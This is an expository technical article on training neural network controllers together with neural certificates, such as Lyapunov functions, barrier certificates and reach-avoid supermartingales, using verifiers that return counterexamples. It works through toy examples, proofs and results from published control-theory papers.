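# Training neural controllers together with neural certificates, using a verifier that returns counterexamples

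## Background: policies, certificates and counterexamples

A neural controller is a neural network that reads the state of a system, such as the position and speed of a drone, and outputs an action. Engineers usually train these networks by trial and error in simulation, often with very good results. For a car or a power grid, good test results may not be enough, and control theorists have long looked for proofs instead. One way to get a proof for a neural controller is to train a second network alongside it, called a certificate, that assigns a number to every state. If those numbers satisfy a few inequalities at every state, the controlled system provably settles at its target or never enters a dangerous region. A separate program, the verifier, checks the inequalities over the whole state space. It returns states where they fail as counterexamples, and training resumes on those states.

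### The controlled system

Time moves in steps. The state $x_t$ is a vector of $n$ real numbers, the controller picks an action $u_t$, and the next state is

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t)$$

where $f$ is the dynamics and $w_t$ is noise, such as a gust of wind. For a pendulum balanced upright, the state has two entries (angle and angular velocity) and the action is the torque at the pivot. A policy $\pi$, which is another name for the controller, is a function from states to actions, so that $u_t = \pi(x_t)$. Putting the policy into the dynamics leaves a system with no free choices in it, the closed loop. Without noise the closed loop is a single map, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write as $g(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$. A certificate proves something about $g$, and $g$ changes whenever $\pi$ does.

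The one-dimensional toy system $f(x,u) = 1.5x + 0.5x^3 + u$, with its target at zero, illustrates most of the ideas. Without control ($u = 0$), the state grows by at least half at every step. The policy $u = -x$ gives the closed loop $g(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x^3$. A state starting at 0.8 then moves to 0.656, to about 0.469, and on towards zero. A state starting at 1.1 moves to about 1.22, then 1.51, and grows without bound. A state starting at exactly 1 stays there.

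Suppose someone tests this policy by simulation, starting at 1.000000001. Each step roughly doubles the distance from 1, so after ten steps the state is about 1.000001 and seems to be at rest. After about thirty steps, it has moved away from 1 permanently. A longer test would catch this start but miss one even closer to 1. There are also infinitely many starting states, so any finite set of runs leaves some untested. Li and colleagues point out that random sampling is not enough, because a claim about a whole domain must hold everywhere in it, whereas ordinary machine learning can tolerate some errors on a test set.

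In *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks*, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues (2020) trained a network with two hidden neurons as a stability certificate for a two-variable system over a disc of radius 100. The first candidate satisfied the conditions at every random sample, but a solver found another state that violated them. Retraining on that state produced a second candidate, which failed at a different state. The third candidate satisfied the conditions over the entire disc.

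A certificate removes the need to reason directly about unlimited time. Its conditions compare each state only with the next one, and induction extends the comparison to all later steps. The conditions must still hold for every state, and most of the work goes into ensuring that they do.

### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

A Lyapunov function $V$ behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the equilibrium $x^*$, positive everywhere else, and it falls at each step. In the discrete-time form that Li and colleagues use, the conditions on a set $S$ around the equilibrium are

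$$V(x^*) = 0, \qquad V(x) > 0 \ \text{ for } x \neq x^*, \qquad V(g(x)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x)$$

for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Applying the third condition, the decrease condition, over and over gives $V(x_t) \le (1-\kappa)^t V(x_0)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ the value drops below one per cent of where it started after 44 steps. For a continuous $V$ on a closed, bounded region, a value that tends to zero forces the state towards the only point where $V$ is zero. In the toy system $V(x) = x^2$ works: its next value is $x^2(0.5 + 0.5x^2)^2$, which is smaller than $x^2$ at every nonzero state between −1 and 1.

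The argument holds only if the trajectory remains in $S$, and checking the decrease condition throughout a box does not ensure this. If $V$ has a long, narrow valley that runs out through one side of the box, a state can move steadily downhill along the valley and leave the box, entering a region where the condition has not been checked.

The standard remedy is to work with a sublevel set, the set of states where $V(x) < \rho$ for some level $\rho$. Li and colleagues require that every state $x$ in a box $\mathcal{B}$ either lies outside the sublevel set, with $V(x) \ge \rho$, or satisfies the decrease condition and has its successor $g(x)$ in $\mathcal{B}$. If a state in the box has a value below $\rho$, its successor is also in the box and has a value of at most $(1-\kappa)V(x)$, which is again below $\rho$. Trajectories that start in the part of the sublevel set inside the box therefore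 never leave it, and since $V$ keeps shrinking along them, they all converge to the equilibrium.

The region of attraction is the set of all starting states from which the closed loop converges, so the verified sublevel set lies inside it. In the toy system with $\rho = 1$, both sets are the open interval $(-1, 1)$. For realistic systems, the verified set is usually smaller than the region of attraction, and the size of the verified set is a common measure of how good a result is.

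Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, choose the level of $V$ after verifying the decrease over a box. They draw a larger box that contains every state reachable from the first in one step, and use the lowest value of $V$ in the ring between the two boxes as the level. If a state in the inner box has $V$ below this level, $V$ decreases at the next step, so the next state cannot be in the ring and must stay in the inner box. They leave out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, because the decrease tends to zero there and numerical tools cannot resolve it. The check can therefore support practical stability, meaning that the state ends up close to the target, but it does not establish convergence to the exact point.

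### Barrier certificates

Stability says little about the route. As Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, remark, the Lyapunov conditions alone allow a system to wander arbitrarily far before it returns (a sublevel set does confine it, but perhaps not to the states one would like). For safety the usual tool is a barrier certificate. Given a set $X_0$ of initial states and a set $X_u$ of unsafe ones, Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems*, state the three conditions on a function $B$ as follows:

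- Initial: $B(x) \le 0$ for every $x$ in $X_0$.
- Separation: $B(x) > 0$ for every $x$ in $X_u$.
- Non-increase: $B(g(x)) \le B(x)$ for every state $x$.

Safety for all time follows by induction. The value of $B$ is at most zero at the start and no step can raise it, so it never becomes positive. Every unsafe state has a positive value, so the system never reaches one. Suppose the toy system has the interval from −1 to 1 as its state space, starts within 0.5 of zero, and is unsafe at distance 0.9 or more from zero. Then $B(x) = x^2 - 0.5$ meets all three conditions, which proves safety without computing any trajectories.

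Murali and colleagues also prove the converse, that every safe discrete-time system has a barrier certificate. They construct one by setting $B$ to 0 on the states that the system can reach and to 1 elsewhere. Writing this function down requires knowing the reachable set, and the purpose of using a certificate is to avoid computing that set. The proof also does not guarantee that a network of a given size can represent a valid $B$, or that training will find one.

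The non-increase condition is stronger than safety requires. It would be enough for every state below the threshold to have its successor below the threshold too, and *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026) uses a condition of this kind, required for every possible value of the disturbance. The stronger condition has a computational advantage, which Prajna and Jadbabaie explained for continuous-time systems in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (2004). When $B$ must be non-increasing everywhere, the valid certificates form a convex set, so convex optimisation can search for one directly. This convexity is lost if the condition applies only where $B = 0$.

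Requiring the certificate's conditions to hold for every disturbance suits noise with known bounds. When the noise is random and the goal is to guarantee a probability of success, the certificate's expected value must decrease instead, which makes the certificate a supermartingale.

### One problem with two quantifiers

Write $\theta$ for the weights of the policy and $\phi$ for the weights of the certificate. Joint training then has to solve

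$$\exists\, \theta, \phi \ \ \forall x \in X: \ \ \text{the conditions hold at } x.$$

An older formulation has no explicit policy. It uses a control Lyapunov function, a function $V$ that some action can lower at every state other than the equilibrium. This condition has the form "there exists a $V$ such that for every $x$ there exists a $u$", and it does not specify how to find the action $u$. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, notes that the action can be found afterwards by solving an optimisation problem over the possible inputs. Training an explicit policy fixes the choice of action in advance and removes the innermost quantifier, but adds weights to fit.

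Chang and colleagues formulate the joint problem as a minimax, choosing the weights that minimise the worst violation over all states. Gradient descent can lower the average violation over a batch of sampled states, but it cannot certify the maximum over a continuum, so a different kind of program, the verifier, handles the inner maximisation. To check that the conditions hold for every state, the verifier searches for a state at which some condition fails. If the search provably covers every state and finds no such failure, this proves that the conditions hold.

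Splitting a "there exists, for all" problem in this way is much older than neural certificates. Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, introduced it in 2006 for writing software. A programmer supplies a sketch, which is a program with holes, and a specification. The task is to find values for the holes such that the program is correct on every input. The method now goes by the name of counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), and it alternates two steps:

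1. Find values that work on the inputs collected so far.
2. Search for any input on which the resulting program fails. If there is one, add it to the collection and go back to the first step; if there is none, stop.

*Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) gives a minimal example, which is to find a constant $c$ such that $c \cdot x = x + x$ for every integer $x$ within a bound. Course notes from the University of Washington trace the loop on this problem by hand. With no inputs collected, any constant is allowed, and the first guess is $c = 0$. The check finds that $x = 1$ gives 0 where the specification requires 2. Once that input is collected, only $c = 2$ fits, and the next check finds no failure, so the loop needed only one of a huge number of possible inputs.

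Solar-Lezama hypothesizes that for most sketches a small set of inputs determines the solution, and that the verification step finds this set automatically. His sketch of the AES encryption cipher had more than 1,024 unknown 32-bit constants, and the synthesizer found them after analysing only 600 candidates. One can construct sketches for which the hypothesis fails, and the loop may then have to go through every input.

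Applying the method to control changes two things. First, a sketch has finitely many inputs, so the loop ends even in the worst case, but a region of real-valued states is infinite. Second, the solver that fills in a sketch produces a candidate guaranteed to work on all the counterexamples so far, while gradient descent may fail to fit them, or may fit a new one and stop fitting an old one. Abate and colleagues therefore say that they cannot guarantee termination in general. The lack of this guarantee does not weaken the proof for a controller and certificate that pass the check.

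### From polynomials to networks

For most of their history, Lyapunov functions were built by hand. Abate describes them as bespoke energy functions that specialists derive from the physics of the system. A quadratic function suffices for linear systems, but there is no general recipe for nonlinear ones.

Sum-of-squares programming automated part of the search for certificates. Deciding whether a polynomial is nonnegative everywhere is hard, but a sum of squares is always nonnegative. For example, $2x^2 - 2xy + y^2$ is nonnegative because it equals $(x-y)^2 + x^2$. Finding such a decomposition amounts to finding a positive semidefinite matrix, which is a convex problem with good solvers. Prajna and Jadbabaie used this to compute barrier certificates, and for polynomials of fixed degree the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of state variables. *A Framework for Worst-Case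 and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2007) extended the idea to upper bounds on the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

This algebraic approach requires polynomial dynamics and sets described by polynomial inequalities. Prajna and Jadbabaie mention that other dynamics can be handled by changing variables or by enclosing them in polynomial dynamics, possibly with some conservatism. The certificate is usually polynomial as well, and Chang and colleagues cite proofs that some very simple stable systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. They add that the solvers are numerically sensitive, so their solutions often don't fully satisfy the conditions.

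Joint synthesis has a further obstacle, probably the most important one here. The decrease condition multiplies the unknown coefficients of $V$ by the unknown coefficients of the policy. The problem can be convex if either set is fixed, but with both free it is bilinear and nonconvex. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) argues that the structure these methods impose also limits what the controller can express, and therefore the closed-loop performance it can reach.

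Neural networks avoid these restrictions because they do not rely on the algebraic formulation. They can approximate a very wide range of functions, and gradient descent can be used even when the problem is bilinear. However, training does not guarantee that a network is a valid certificate, so a separate check must establish this afterwards. On four polynomial systems, Abate and colleagues obtained neural certificates over domains as wide as those of a sum-of-squares tool or wider, in similar or less time. They trained no policy, so this result is evidence only about learning certificates.

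Control researchers used loops of a learner and a falsifier before they brought in neural networks. According to Chang and colleagues, that earlier work searched for Lyapunov functions among high-degree polynomials and could not learn an explicit policy at the same time because of the bilinear problem. Their *Neural Lyapunov Control*, first presented in 2019, learned both. It worked in continuous time, started the policy from a classical linear controller, and passed each candidate pair to dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints over real numbers. On tasks such as drone landing and wheeled-vehicle path following, they reported much larger verified regions of attraction than linear and sum-of-squares methods gave. They write that the policy was almost always linear in practice, so the neural part was mainly the certificate.

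In 2021, Dai and colleagues used neural networks for both the policy and the Lyapunov function, training them together for discrete-time systems whose dynamics were also given by a neural network. Ledesma Martin and Pauli trace their line of work back to that method. Also in 2021, Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger used neural supermartingales to verify the stability of stochastic systems. In 2022 they turned to learning policies that, with at least a required probability, reach a target while avoiding unsafe states.

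## Reach-avoid supermartingales: proving a probability of success

A Lyapunov function has to fall at every step, and random noise usually makes that impossible. Take the closed loop $x_{t+1} = 0.5x_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. From $x = 2$, a draw of $+1$ leaves the state at 2, so no function of the state can fall there for every draw. The value can even rise. If $V(x) = x^2$, a step from $x = 1.5$ takes $V$ from 2.25 to about 3.06 on a draw of $+1$, and to about 0.06 on a draw of $-1$. Planning for the worst case doesn't help, because the worst case includes an endless run of $+1$s, which keeps the state at 2 forever but has probability zero.

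From $x = 1.5$, the average next value of $V$ is about 1.56, well below the current 2.25. In general, the average next value is $0.25x^2 + 1$, which is lower than $x^2$ only when $|x|$ is above about 1.155. Closer to zero, the noise outweighs the controller, so the target has to be a region rather than a single point. *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect in simulation, where a policy brings a two-dimensional system to rest at one point without noise but fails to do so with noise.

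A supermartingale is a sequence of random numbers $M_0, M_1, M_2, \dots$ whose next value is on average no higher than the present one, whatever has happened so far:

$$\mathbb{E}[M_{t+1} \mid M_0, \dots, M_t] \le M_t.$$

The bar restricts the average to futures that share the same past. The usual example of a supermartingale is a gambler's money in a casino. The gambler may win ten rounds in a row, but no history of play makes the next round favourable.

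In a closed loop, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state, because the policy takes only that state as input and each noise draw is independent of earlier ones. The requirement on a certificate therefore becomes an inequality on individual states, $\mathbb{E}_w[V(f(x,\pi(x),w))] \le V(x)$. As with the Lyapunov conditions, a verifier can check this inequality without computing trajectories.

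### The four conditions

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced the reach-avoid supermartingale (RASM). The problem has a set $X_0$ of initial states, a target set $X_\star$, an unsafe set $X_u$ that does not overlap the target, and a required probability $p$ below 1. From every initial state, the system must, with probability at least $p$, reach the target without entering the unsafe set first. The guarantee ends when the system reaches the target, so it may later leave the target or even enter the unsafe set.

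A continuous function $V$ is a RASM if it meets four conditions:

- Nonnegativity: $V(x) \ge 0$ for every state $x$.
- Initial: $V(x) \le 1$ for every $x$ in $X_0$.
- Safety: $V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ for every $x$ in $X_u$.
- Expected decrease: there is an $\epsilon > 0$ such that $\mathbb{E}_w[V(f(x,\pi(x),w))] \le V(x) - \epsilon$ for every $x$ outside the target with $V(x) \le \frac{1}{1-p}$.

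Only the last condition involves the policy. It does not apply where $V$ is above the unsafe level $\frac{1}{1-p}$, because a trajectory that reaches such a state already counts as a failure in the proof.

Suppose a walker on the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on steps down with probability 0.6 and up with probability 0.4. The walker starts at 1, the target is 0, and every position from 10 upwards is unsafe. The function $V(x) = x$ is a RASM for $p = 0.9$ because it equals 1 at the start, is at least 10 on the unsafe positions, and falls by 0.2 on average at each step. The walker therefore reaches 0 before 10 with probability at least 0.9.

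The exact probability is about 99.1%, considerably higher than the bound this certificate proves. A more sharply curved function, $V(x) = (1.4^x - 1)/0.4$, is also 1 at the start but about 69.8 at position 10. Its expected value still falls by at least 0.04 per step, and it proves a probability of at least 98.6%. A RASM gives a lower bound on the probability of success, and the shape of $V$ determines how tight that bound is.

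### Why the conditions are enough

For a fixed initial state $x_0$, the sequence $V(x_0), V(x_1), \dots$ need not be a supermartingale, because the decrease condition does not cover states in the target or above the unsafe level. Žikelić and colleagues therefore work with a stopped process $M_t$, which equals $V(x_t)$ until the system enters the target or $V$ reaches $\frac{1}{1-p}$. From then on, $M_t$ is 0 if the system entered the target first and $\frac{1}{1-p}$ if $V$ reached that level first.

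Neither replacement can raise the value, because $V$ is nonnegative everywhere and the value of $V$ that triggers the second replacement is at least $\frac{1}{1-p}$. Before the stop, the average next value of $M$ is therefore at most $M_t - \epsilon$, and after the stop $M$ is constant. So $M_t$ is a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 or below.

A theorem of Doob's guarantees that every nonnegative supermartingale converges with probability 1, but convergence alone does not prevent the system from wandering forever without reaching either the target or the unsafe set. The fixed $\epsilon$ rules this out. Until the process stops, $M$ decreases by at least $\epsilon$ per step on average, and it starts at $V(x_0)$ and cannot fall below zero. The average number of steps before the stop is therefore at most $V(x_0)/\epsilon$, which is finite, so the process stops with probability 1.

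For the walker with $V(x) = x$, this bound is $1/0.2 = 5$ steps, and the true average is about 4.6. The appendix to Žikelić and colleagues' paper leaves out the division by $\epsilon$, which would wrongly give a bound of one step here. This error does not affect their theorem, because the proof only requires the average to be finite.

The process therefore ends either at 0 or at the unsafe level, and what remains is to bound the chance of the second ending. Let $q$ be the probability that $M$ ever reaches some level $\lambda$, and suppose that an observer stops watching when it does. The average value at that point is at least $\lambda q$, because every other outcome contributes zero or more. The average of a supermartingale never rises above its starting value, so $\lambda q$ is at most $V(x_0)$. This is the maximal inequality:

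$$\mathbb{P}\Big[\sup_{t \ge 0} M_t \ge \lambda\Big] \le \frac{V(x_0)}{\lambda}.$$

Setting $\lambda = \frac{1}{1-p}$ gives a failure probability of at most $(1-p)V(x_0)$, which is at most $1-p$. In all other cases the process ends at 0, so the system has reached the target and $V$ stayed below the unsafe level until then. The system has therefore entered no unsafe state, since $V$ is at or above that level in all of them.

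The inequality cannot be improved in general. A gambler who starts with one coin, bets one coin at a time in a fair game, and stops at zero or ten coins reaches ten with probability exactly 1/10, which equals the bound. Because the bound depends on $V(x_0)$, it can be tighter than the one stated in the theorem. With $p = 0.9$, an initial state where $V$ is 0.5 has a failure probability of at most 5%.

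### How the unsafe level grows

The unsafe level is the reciprocal of the allowed chance of failure, so each extra nine in the required probability multiplies the level by ten. In the noisy pendulum task on which Žikelić and colleagues tested their method, the initial states have angles of up to 0.3 either side of upright, and the unsafe states begin at an angle of 0.6. $V$ therefore has to rise from at most 1 to the unsafe level over a distance of 0.3, which sets a minimum for its steepest slope.

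| Required probability $p$ | Allowed chance of failure | Unsafe level | Minimum steepest slope on the pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 in 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 1 in 100 | 100 | 330 |
| 0.9999 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 33,330 |

The steepest slope of $V$ sets its Lipschitz constant, a bound on how fast its output can change relative to its input. Many verifiers check $V$ at the points of a grid and use this constant to bound its values between them, so a steep $V$ needs a fine grid. One remedy is to train a network to represent the logarithm of $V$.

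### Cases at the edge of the definition

When $p = 1$ and there is an unsafe set, $\frac{1}{1-p}$ is undefined, and Žikelić and colleagues exclude the case. A single certificate can't prove probabilities arbitrarily close to 1 either, because a continuous function on a closed, bounded state space has a maximum. If that maximum is 1,000, the certificate can prove a probability of at most 99.9%. If the noise is bounded and the policy avoids the unsafe set under every possible disturbance, a barrier certificate that accounts for all disturbances can prove safety, and a second certificate can prove arrival. If there is no unsafe set, the safety condition drops out, the expected decrease has to hold at every state outside the target, and the proof gives arrival with probability 1.

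If the target is empty, the problem becomes pure safety, meaning that the system should avoid the unsafe set forever with probability at least $p$. Žikelić and colleagues present this as a special case of their definition, and add that with $\epsilon = 0$ it coincides with the stochastic barrier functions that Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas introduced in 2007. In fact, $\epsilon$ must be zero here, because with no target the decrease condition applies even at the state where $V$ is lowest, and the expected next value cannot be lower still. The same argument shows that when there is a target, a RASM must take its lowest value inside it.

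If the target is nonempty, however, a certificate with $\epsilon = 0$ would not prove that the system reaches it. A robot that never moves satisfies the weakened decrease condition for any $V$, because $V$ has the same value at every step. Such a certificate would still prove safety, even though the robot would never reach the target.

### The comparison with ranking supermartingales

Lechner and colleagues had earlier used a simpler certificate, the ranking supermartingale, which was devised to prove that randomised programs terminate. It is a nonnegative continuous function $V$ that falls by at least $\epsilon$ on average in each step from a state outside the target. It proves that the system reaches the target with probability 1 from any starting state $x_0$, in at most $V(x_0)/\epsilon$ steps on average. The probability of needing $t$ steps or more is at most $V(x_0)/(\epsilon t)$, and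 it falls exponentially with $t$ if the state can move only a bounded distance in one step.

Older stochastic Lyapunov functions give no bound on the time. They require some decrease at each state, but no common minimum decrease $\epsilon$, and they must be exactly zero throughout the target. Lechner and colleagues point out that having to be exactly zero there would be quite restrictive for a neural network. A fixed $\epsilon$ makes this unnecessary.

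However, a ranking supermartingale does not distinguish unsafe states from safe ones, so it must decrease even at unsafe states, which rules out many ordinary systems. If a drone stays where it crashes, it never reaches the target from there, so no ranking supermartingale exists for it. A RASM may still exist, because its decrease condition does not apply where its value is above the unsafe level.

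Žikelić and colleagues measured how much it helps to treat arrival and safety together. As a baseline, they trained a ranking supermartingale without reference to the unsafe set, rescaled it to be at most 1 on the initial states, and found a lower bound on its values over the unsafe set. The safety condition converts this bound into a probability. For the RASM, they tried several probability thresholds and reported the highest one their method verified. The tasks were a two-dimensional linear system with limited actions, the noisy pendulum, and steering past two obstacles to a target.

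| Task | Rescaled ranking supermartingale | RASM |
|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | No certificate | 90.4% |

The pendulum result is the most informative. The baseline's bound of 47.9% means that its verified value on the unsafe set was only about 1.9 times the highest initial value, against about 12.7 times for the RASM. Nothing in the baseline's training had pushed the values up on the unsafe set. The percentages are proved lower bounds, so the policies may well do better in practice. The evidence comes from three small tasks and a baseline that the same researchers built, because no earlier method gave such guarantees over unlimited time. It does support the narrower conclusion that a certificate's training should take the unsafe set into account.

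### Continuous time

Physical systems do not move in steps, and a certificate for a discretised model does not automatically hold for the original. Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, work directly with stochastic differential equations, $dX_t = f\,dt + g\,dW_t$, where $f$ is the drift, $g$ is the strength of the noise and $W_t$ is Brownian motion. The average rate of change of $V$ takes the place of the average change over one step. For a single variable, and a $V$ that does not depend on time, this rate is

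$$\mathsf{G}V = f\,V' + \tfrac{1}{2}g^2\,V''.$$

The second term appears only when the system has noise. Where $V$ curves upwards, noise raises the average value of $V$ even if it pushes the state equally in both directions.

For $dX_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}X_t\,dt + dW_t$ and $V(x) = x^2$, the expected rate of change of $V$ is $1 - x^2$, so $V$ falls on average when $|x|$ is above 1. The matching discrete system halves the state at each step and adds noise of variance 1, which raises the threshold to 1.155, as in the first example of this section. With this $V$, a target of $|x| \le 1.1$ therefore passes the decrease check in continuous time but fails it in discrete time. Neustroev and colleagues compare the same two kinds of system and find that they decay at different rates, 0.5 per unit of time for the continuous system and about 0.69 for the discrete one.

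Their certificate also covers what happens after the system reaches the target. It uses four levels, $\alpha_S < \beta_S < \alpha_{RA} < \beta_{RA}$. The upper two correspond to 1 and $\frac{1}{1-p}$, and give a probability of at least $1 - \alpha_{RA}/\beta_{RA}$ of reaching the target safely. The lower two define a basin inside the target, where $V$ must keep falling until it reaches $\alpha_S$. From then on, the system stays in the target with probability at least $1 - \alpha_S/\beta_S$. With levels of 0.05, 0.5, 1 and 10, both probabilities are at least 90%. The method certifies a given policy but does not train one. It also requires $V$ to be twice differentiable, which excludes ReLU networks because they are piecewise linear.

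### Richer specifications

Many tasks require more than reaching one set of states while avoiding another. A delivery robot might have to keep visiting two depots forever while staying out of a stairwell. Such requirements are omega-regular properties, a class of properties of infinite runs that includes everything expressible in linear temporal logic. The standard technique is to translate the requirement into an automaton, a finite machine that tracks progress, and run it alongside the system. The run meets the requirement if the automaton passes through its accepting states infinitely often.

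*Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) gave the first certificate that proves such properties with a stated probability. It has two parts. A safety function bounds the probability that the combined system leaves a given region by $1-p$. Within that region, a liveness function falls on average at every non-accepting state and may rise by a bounded amount at accepting ones, so the system must keep returning to accepting states as long as it stays in the region. Where the automaton has a choice of transitions, the same choice has to satisfy the conditions on both functions.

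The safety function must start at or below a negative number $\eta$, be at least 0 at states from which the automaton can no longer succeed, and fall by at least $\epsilon$ on average at each step. If its change in one step always lies within an interval of length $M$, the probability of remaining in the region is at least $1 - \exp(8\eta\epsilon/M^2)$. Henzinger and colleagues consider a random walk that starts between 2 and 3, adds a uniform draw from $[-2, 1]$ at each step, and gets stuck if it passes 100. The task is to visit the negative numbers infinitely often. The function $x - 100$ has $\eta = -97$, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $M = 3$, so the chance of getting stuck is below one in $10^{18}$.

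A RASM that is linear in $x$ proves a probability of only about 95% for the simpler task of reaching zero before 100. An exponential RASM can match the stronger figure, but its values have to span more than 18 orders of magnitude. The safety function avoids this because it can take arbitrarily negative values. However, it has to keep decreasing forever, so it cannot have a lowest value. As defined, the certificate therefore suits unbounded systems like this walk better than the bounded state spaces usual in neural control. The automated search that Henzinger and colleagues provide is also limited to polynomial dynamics and polynomial certificates, so it does not handle networks.

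All of these results are soundness results, meaning that if a certificate exists, the property holds. The converse is completeness, meaning that every system with the property has a certificate. Completeness can fail when $\epsilon$ is fixed. *Complete Omega-regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) describes a casino that lends money without limit. A gambler tosses a fair coin while solvent and a slightly unfavourable one while in debt. The gambler falls into debt with probability 1, but the average time until this first happens is infinite. A ranking supermartingale would bound that average by $V(x_0)/\epsilon$, so none exists, even though the property holds.

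Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues give the first sound and complete certificates for omega-regular properties. They are complete for properties that hold with probability 1, and for lower probabilities the certified value can be made arbitrarily close to the true one. Any omega-regular property can be written as a list of requirements of the form "visit the set $A$ only finitely often, or visit the set $B$ infinitely often". The method looks for a region in which the system remains with a high enough probability. From every state there, the system must with probability 1 leave the region, reach $B$, or reach a smaller region from which its chance of returning to $A$ is at most some fixed number below 1. If it enters that smaller region repeatedly, then with probability 1 it eventually stops returning to $A$. The proof that suitable regions exist covers any state space, including continuous ones,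 but the finished certificates cover only countably infinite ones, such as the casino's whole-number balances. The result therefore does not yet extend to a typical neural controller. Like the converse theorem for barrier certificates, it proves only that a certificate exists, not that training will find one.

### Value functions as certificates

Reinforcement learning, the usual way to train a neural policy, often produces something close to a certificate as a by-product. A value function $V^\pi(s)$ estimates the total reward that the policy $\pi$ will collect from state $s$, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that if $C$ is the largest possible total reward, then under a suitable reward the function $W(s) = C - V^\pi(s)$ is a supermartingale certificate.

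The simplest case is a reward of 1 in the target and 0 elsewhere, for a policy that must keep returning to the target. Outside the target, the value of a state is $\gamma$ times the average value of the next state, so the average value rises by a factor of $1/\gamma$ at each step and $W$ falls. For the same $\epsilon$ to work at every state outside the target, the average time to reach the target from those states must also have a common bound $H$. Then $\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\gamma^{H-1}$ works. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H = 100$, this is about 0.0037, which leaves little room for error in the estimate of $V^\pi$.

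For general omega-regular properties, Abate and colleagues offer two reward designs. The first requires knowing which regions the system can never leave under the policy, and they consider computing these regions generally unrealistic. The second needs only the specification, but it discounts only some states, and how this affects learning from data is an open question.

They tested both designs on a slippery maze of 400 cells, with eight specifications and two policies for each. The certificate conditions held for all eight policies that satisfied their specification with probability 1, and failed for the eight that did not, including one that succeeded 83% of the time. The maze is small enough to compute the value functions exactly, so the experiment confirms the theorem but does not test whether a learned value function would meet the conditions. The certificates apply only to success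 with probability 1, so they cannot replace a RASM for a noisy system with a small chance of failure. A learned value function could still serve as a candidate, because any candidate verified to meet the certificate conditions is a proof, however it was obtained.

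## One pass through the training loop

The training loop alternates between running gradient descent on a finite set of states and checking the whole state space. Abate calls this interaction between an imprecise learner and a formal verifier "admittedly unintuitive", but notes that it works on a surprisingly wide range of problems.

Žikelić and colleagues set out the loop in full for RASMs:

1. Pretrain the policy with reinforcement learning.
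2. Lay a grid over the state space and build three training sets from its points: initial states, unsafe states, and states outside the target.
3. Train the certificate on these sets while the policy stays fixed.
4. Run the verifier. If all the conditions hold, return the policy and its guarantee.
5. If not, add the counterexamples to the training sets, train both networks together, make the grid finer, and go back to step 4.

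If time runs out (after three hours in the experiments), the algorithm returns "Unknown". The stability loop in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2022) also returns no policy if it times out. A timeout does not show that the policy is unsafe, because there may be a valid certificate that the learner failed to find.

Žikelić and colleagues pretrain the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy earns a reward of 1 for each step in the target and −1 for each step in the unsafe set. In their main experiment, pretraining lasts 100 iterations of 30 simulated episodes each. They pretrain because learning two networks at once can be unstable. Each network's loss depends on the other network, and the terms of the loss differ in scale. Chang and colleagues start their policy from a classical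 linear controller for a similar reason, but give the certificate random initial weights.

### The Lyapunov risk

Chang and colleagues work in continuous time, with dynamics $\dot x = f(x,u)$ and the equilibrium at zero. Their decrease condition concerns the rate at which $V$ changes along a trajectory,

$$\dot V(x) = \nabla V_\phi(x) \cdot f(x, \pi_\theta(x)),$$

which must be negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. As before, $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy and $\phi$ for those of the certificate. The learner minimises the Lyapunov risk, which over $N$ sampled states is

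$$L(\theta,\phi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\max(0, -V_\phi(x_i)) + \max(0, \dot V(x_i))\Big) + V_\phi(0)^2.$$

Inside the sum, one term penalises states where $V$ is negative and the other penalises states where $V$ is rising. The last term penalises a nonzero value at the equilibrium. A state that meets both conditions contributes nothing to the sum, so only violating states push the weights. The policy appears only in $\dot V$, so the decrease term is the only one that sends it a gradient. (The published pseudocode adds the gradient to the weights. It should subtract it, since the aim is to minimise the risk.)

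Every Lyapunov function has a risk of zero, but so does the function that is zero everywhere, which does not prove stability. The verifier would reject that function because it searches for states with $V(x) \le 0$ or $\dot V(x) \ge 0$, but minimising the risk does not move the learner away from it. Chang and colleagues describe an optional term, the average of $\lVert x\rVert - \alpha V(x)$ over the samples, which they use to enlarge the region of attraction. Minimising this term increases $V$, so it also discourages a collapse to zero.

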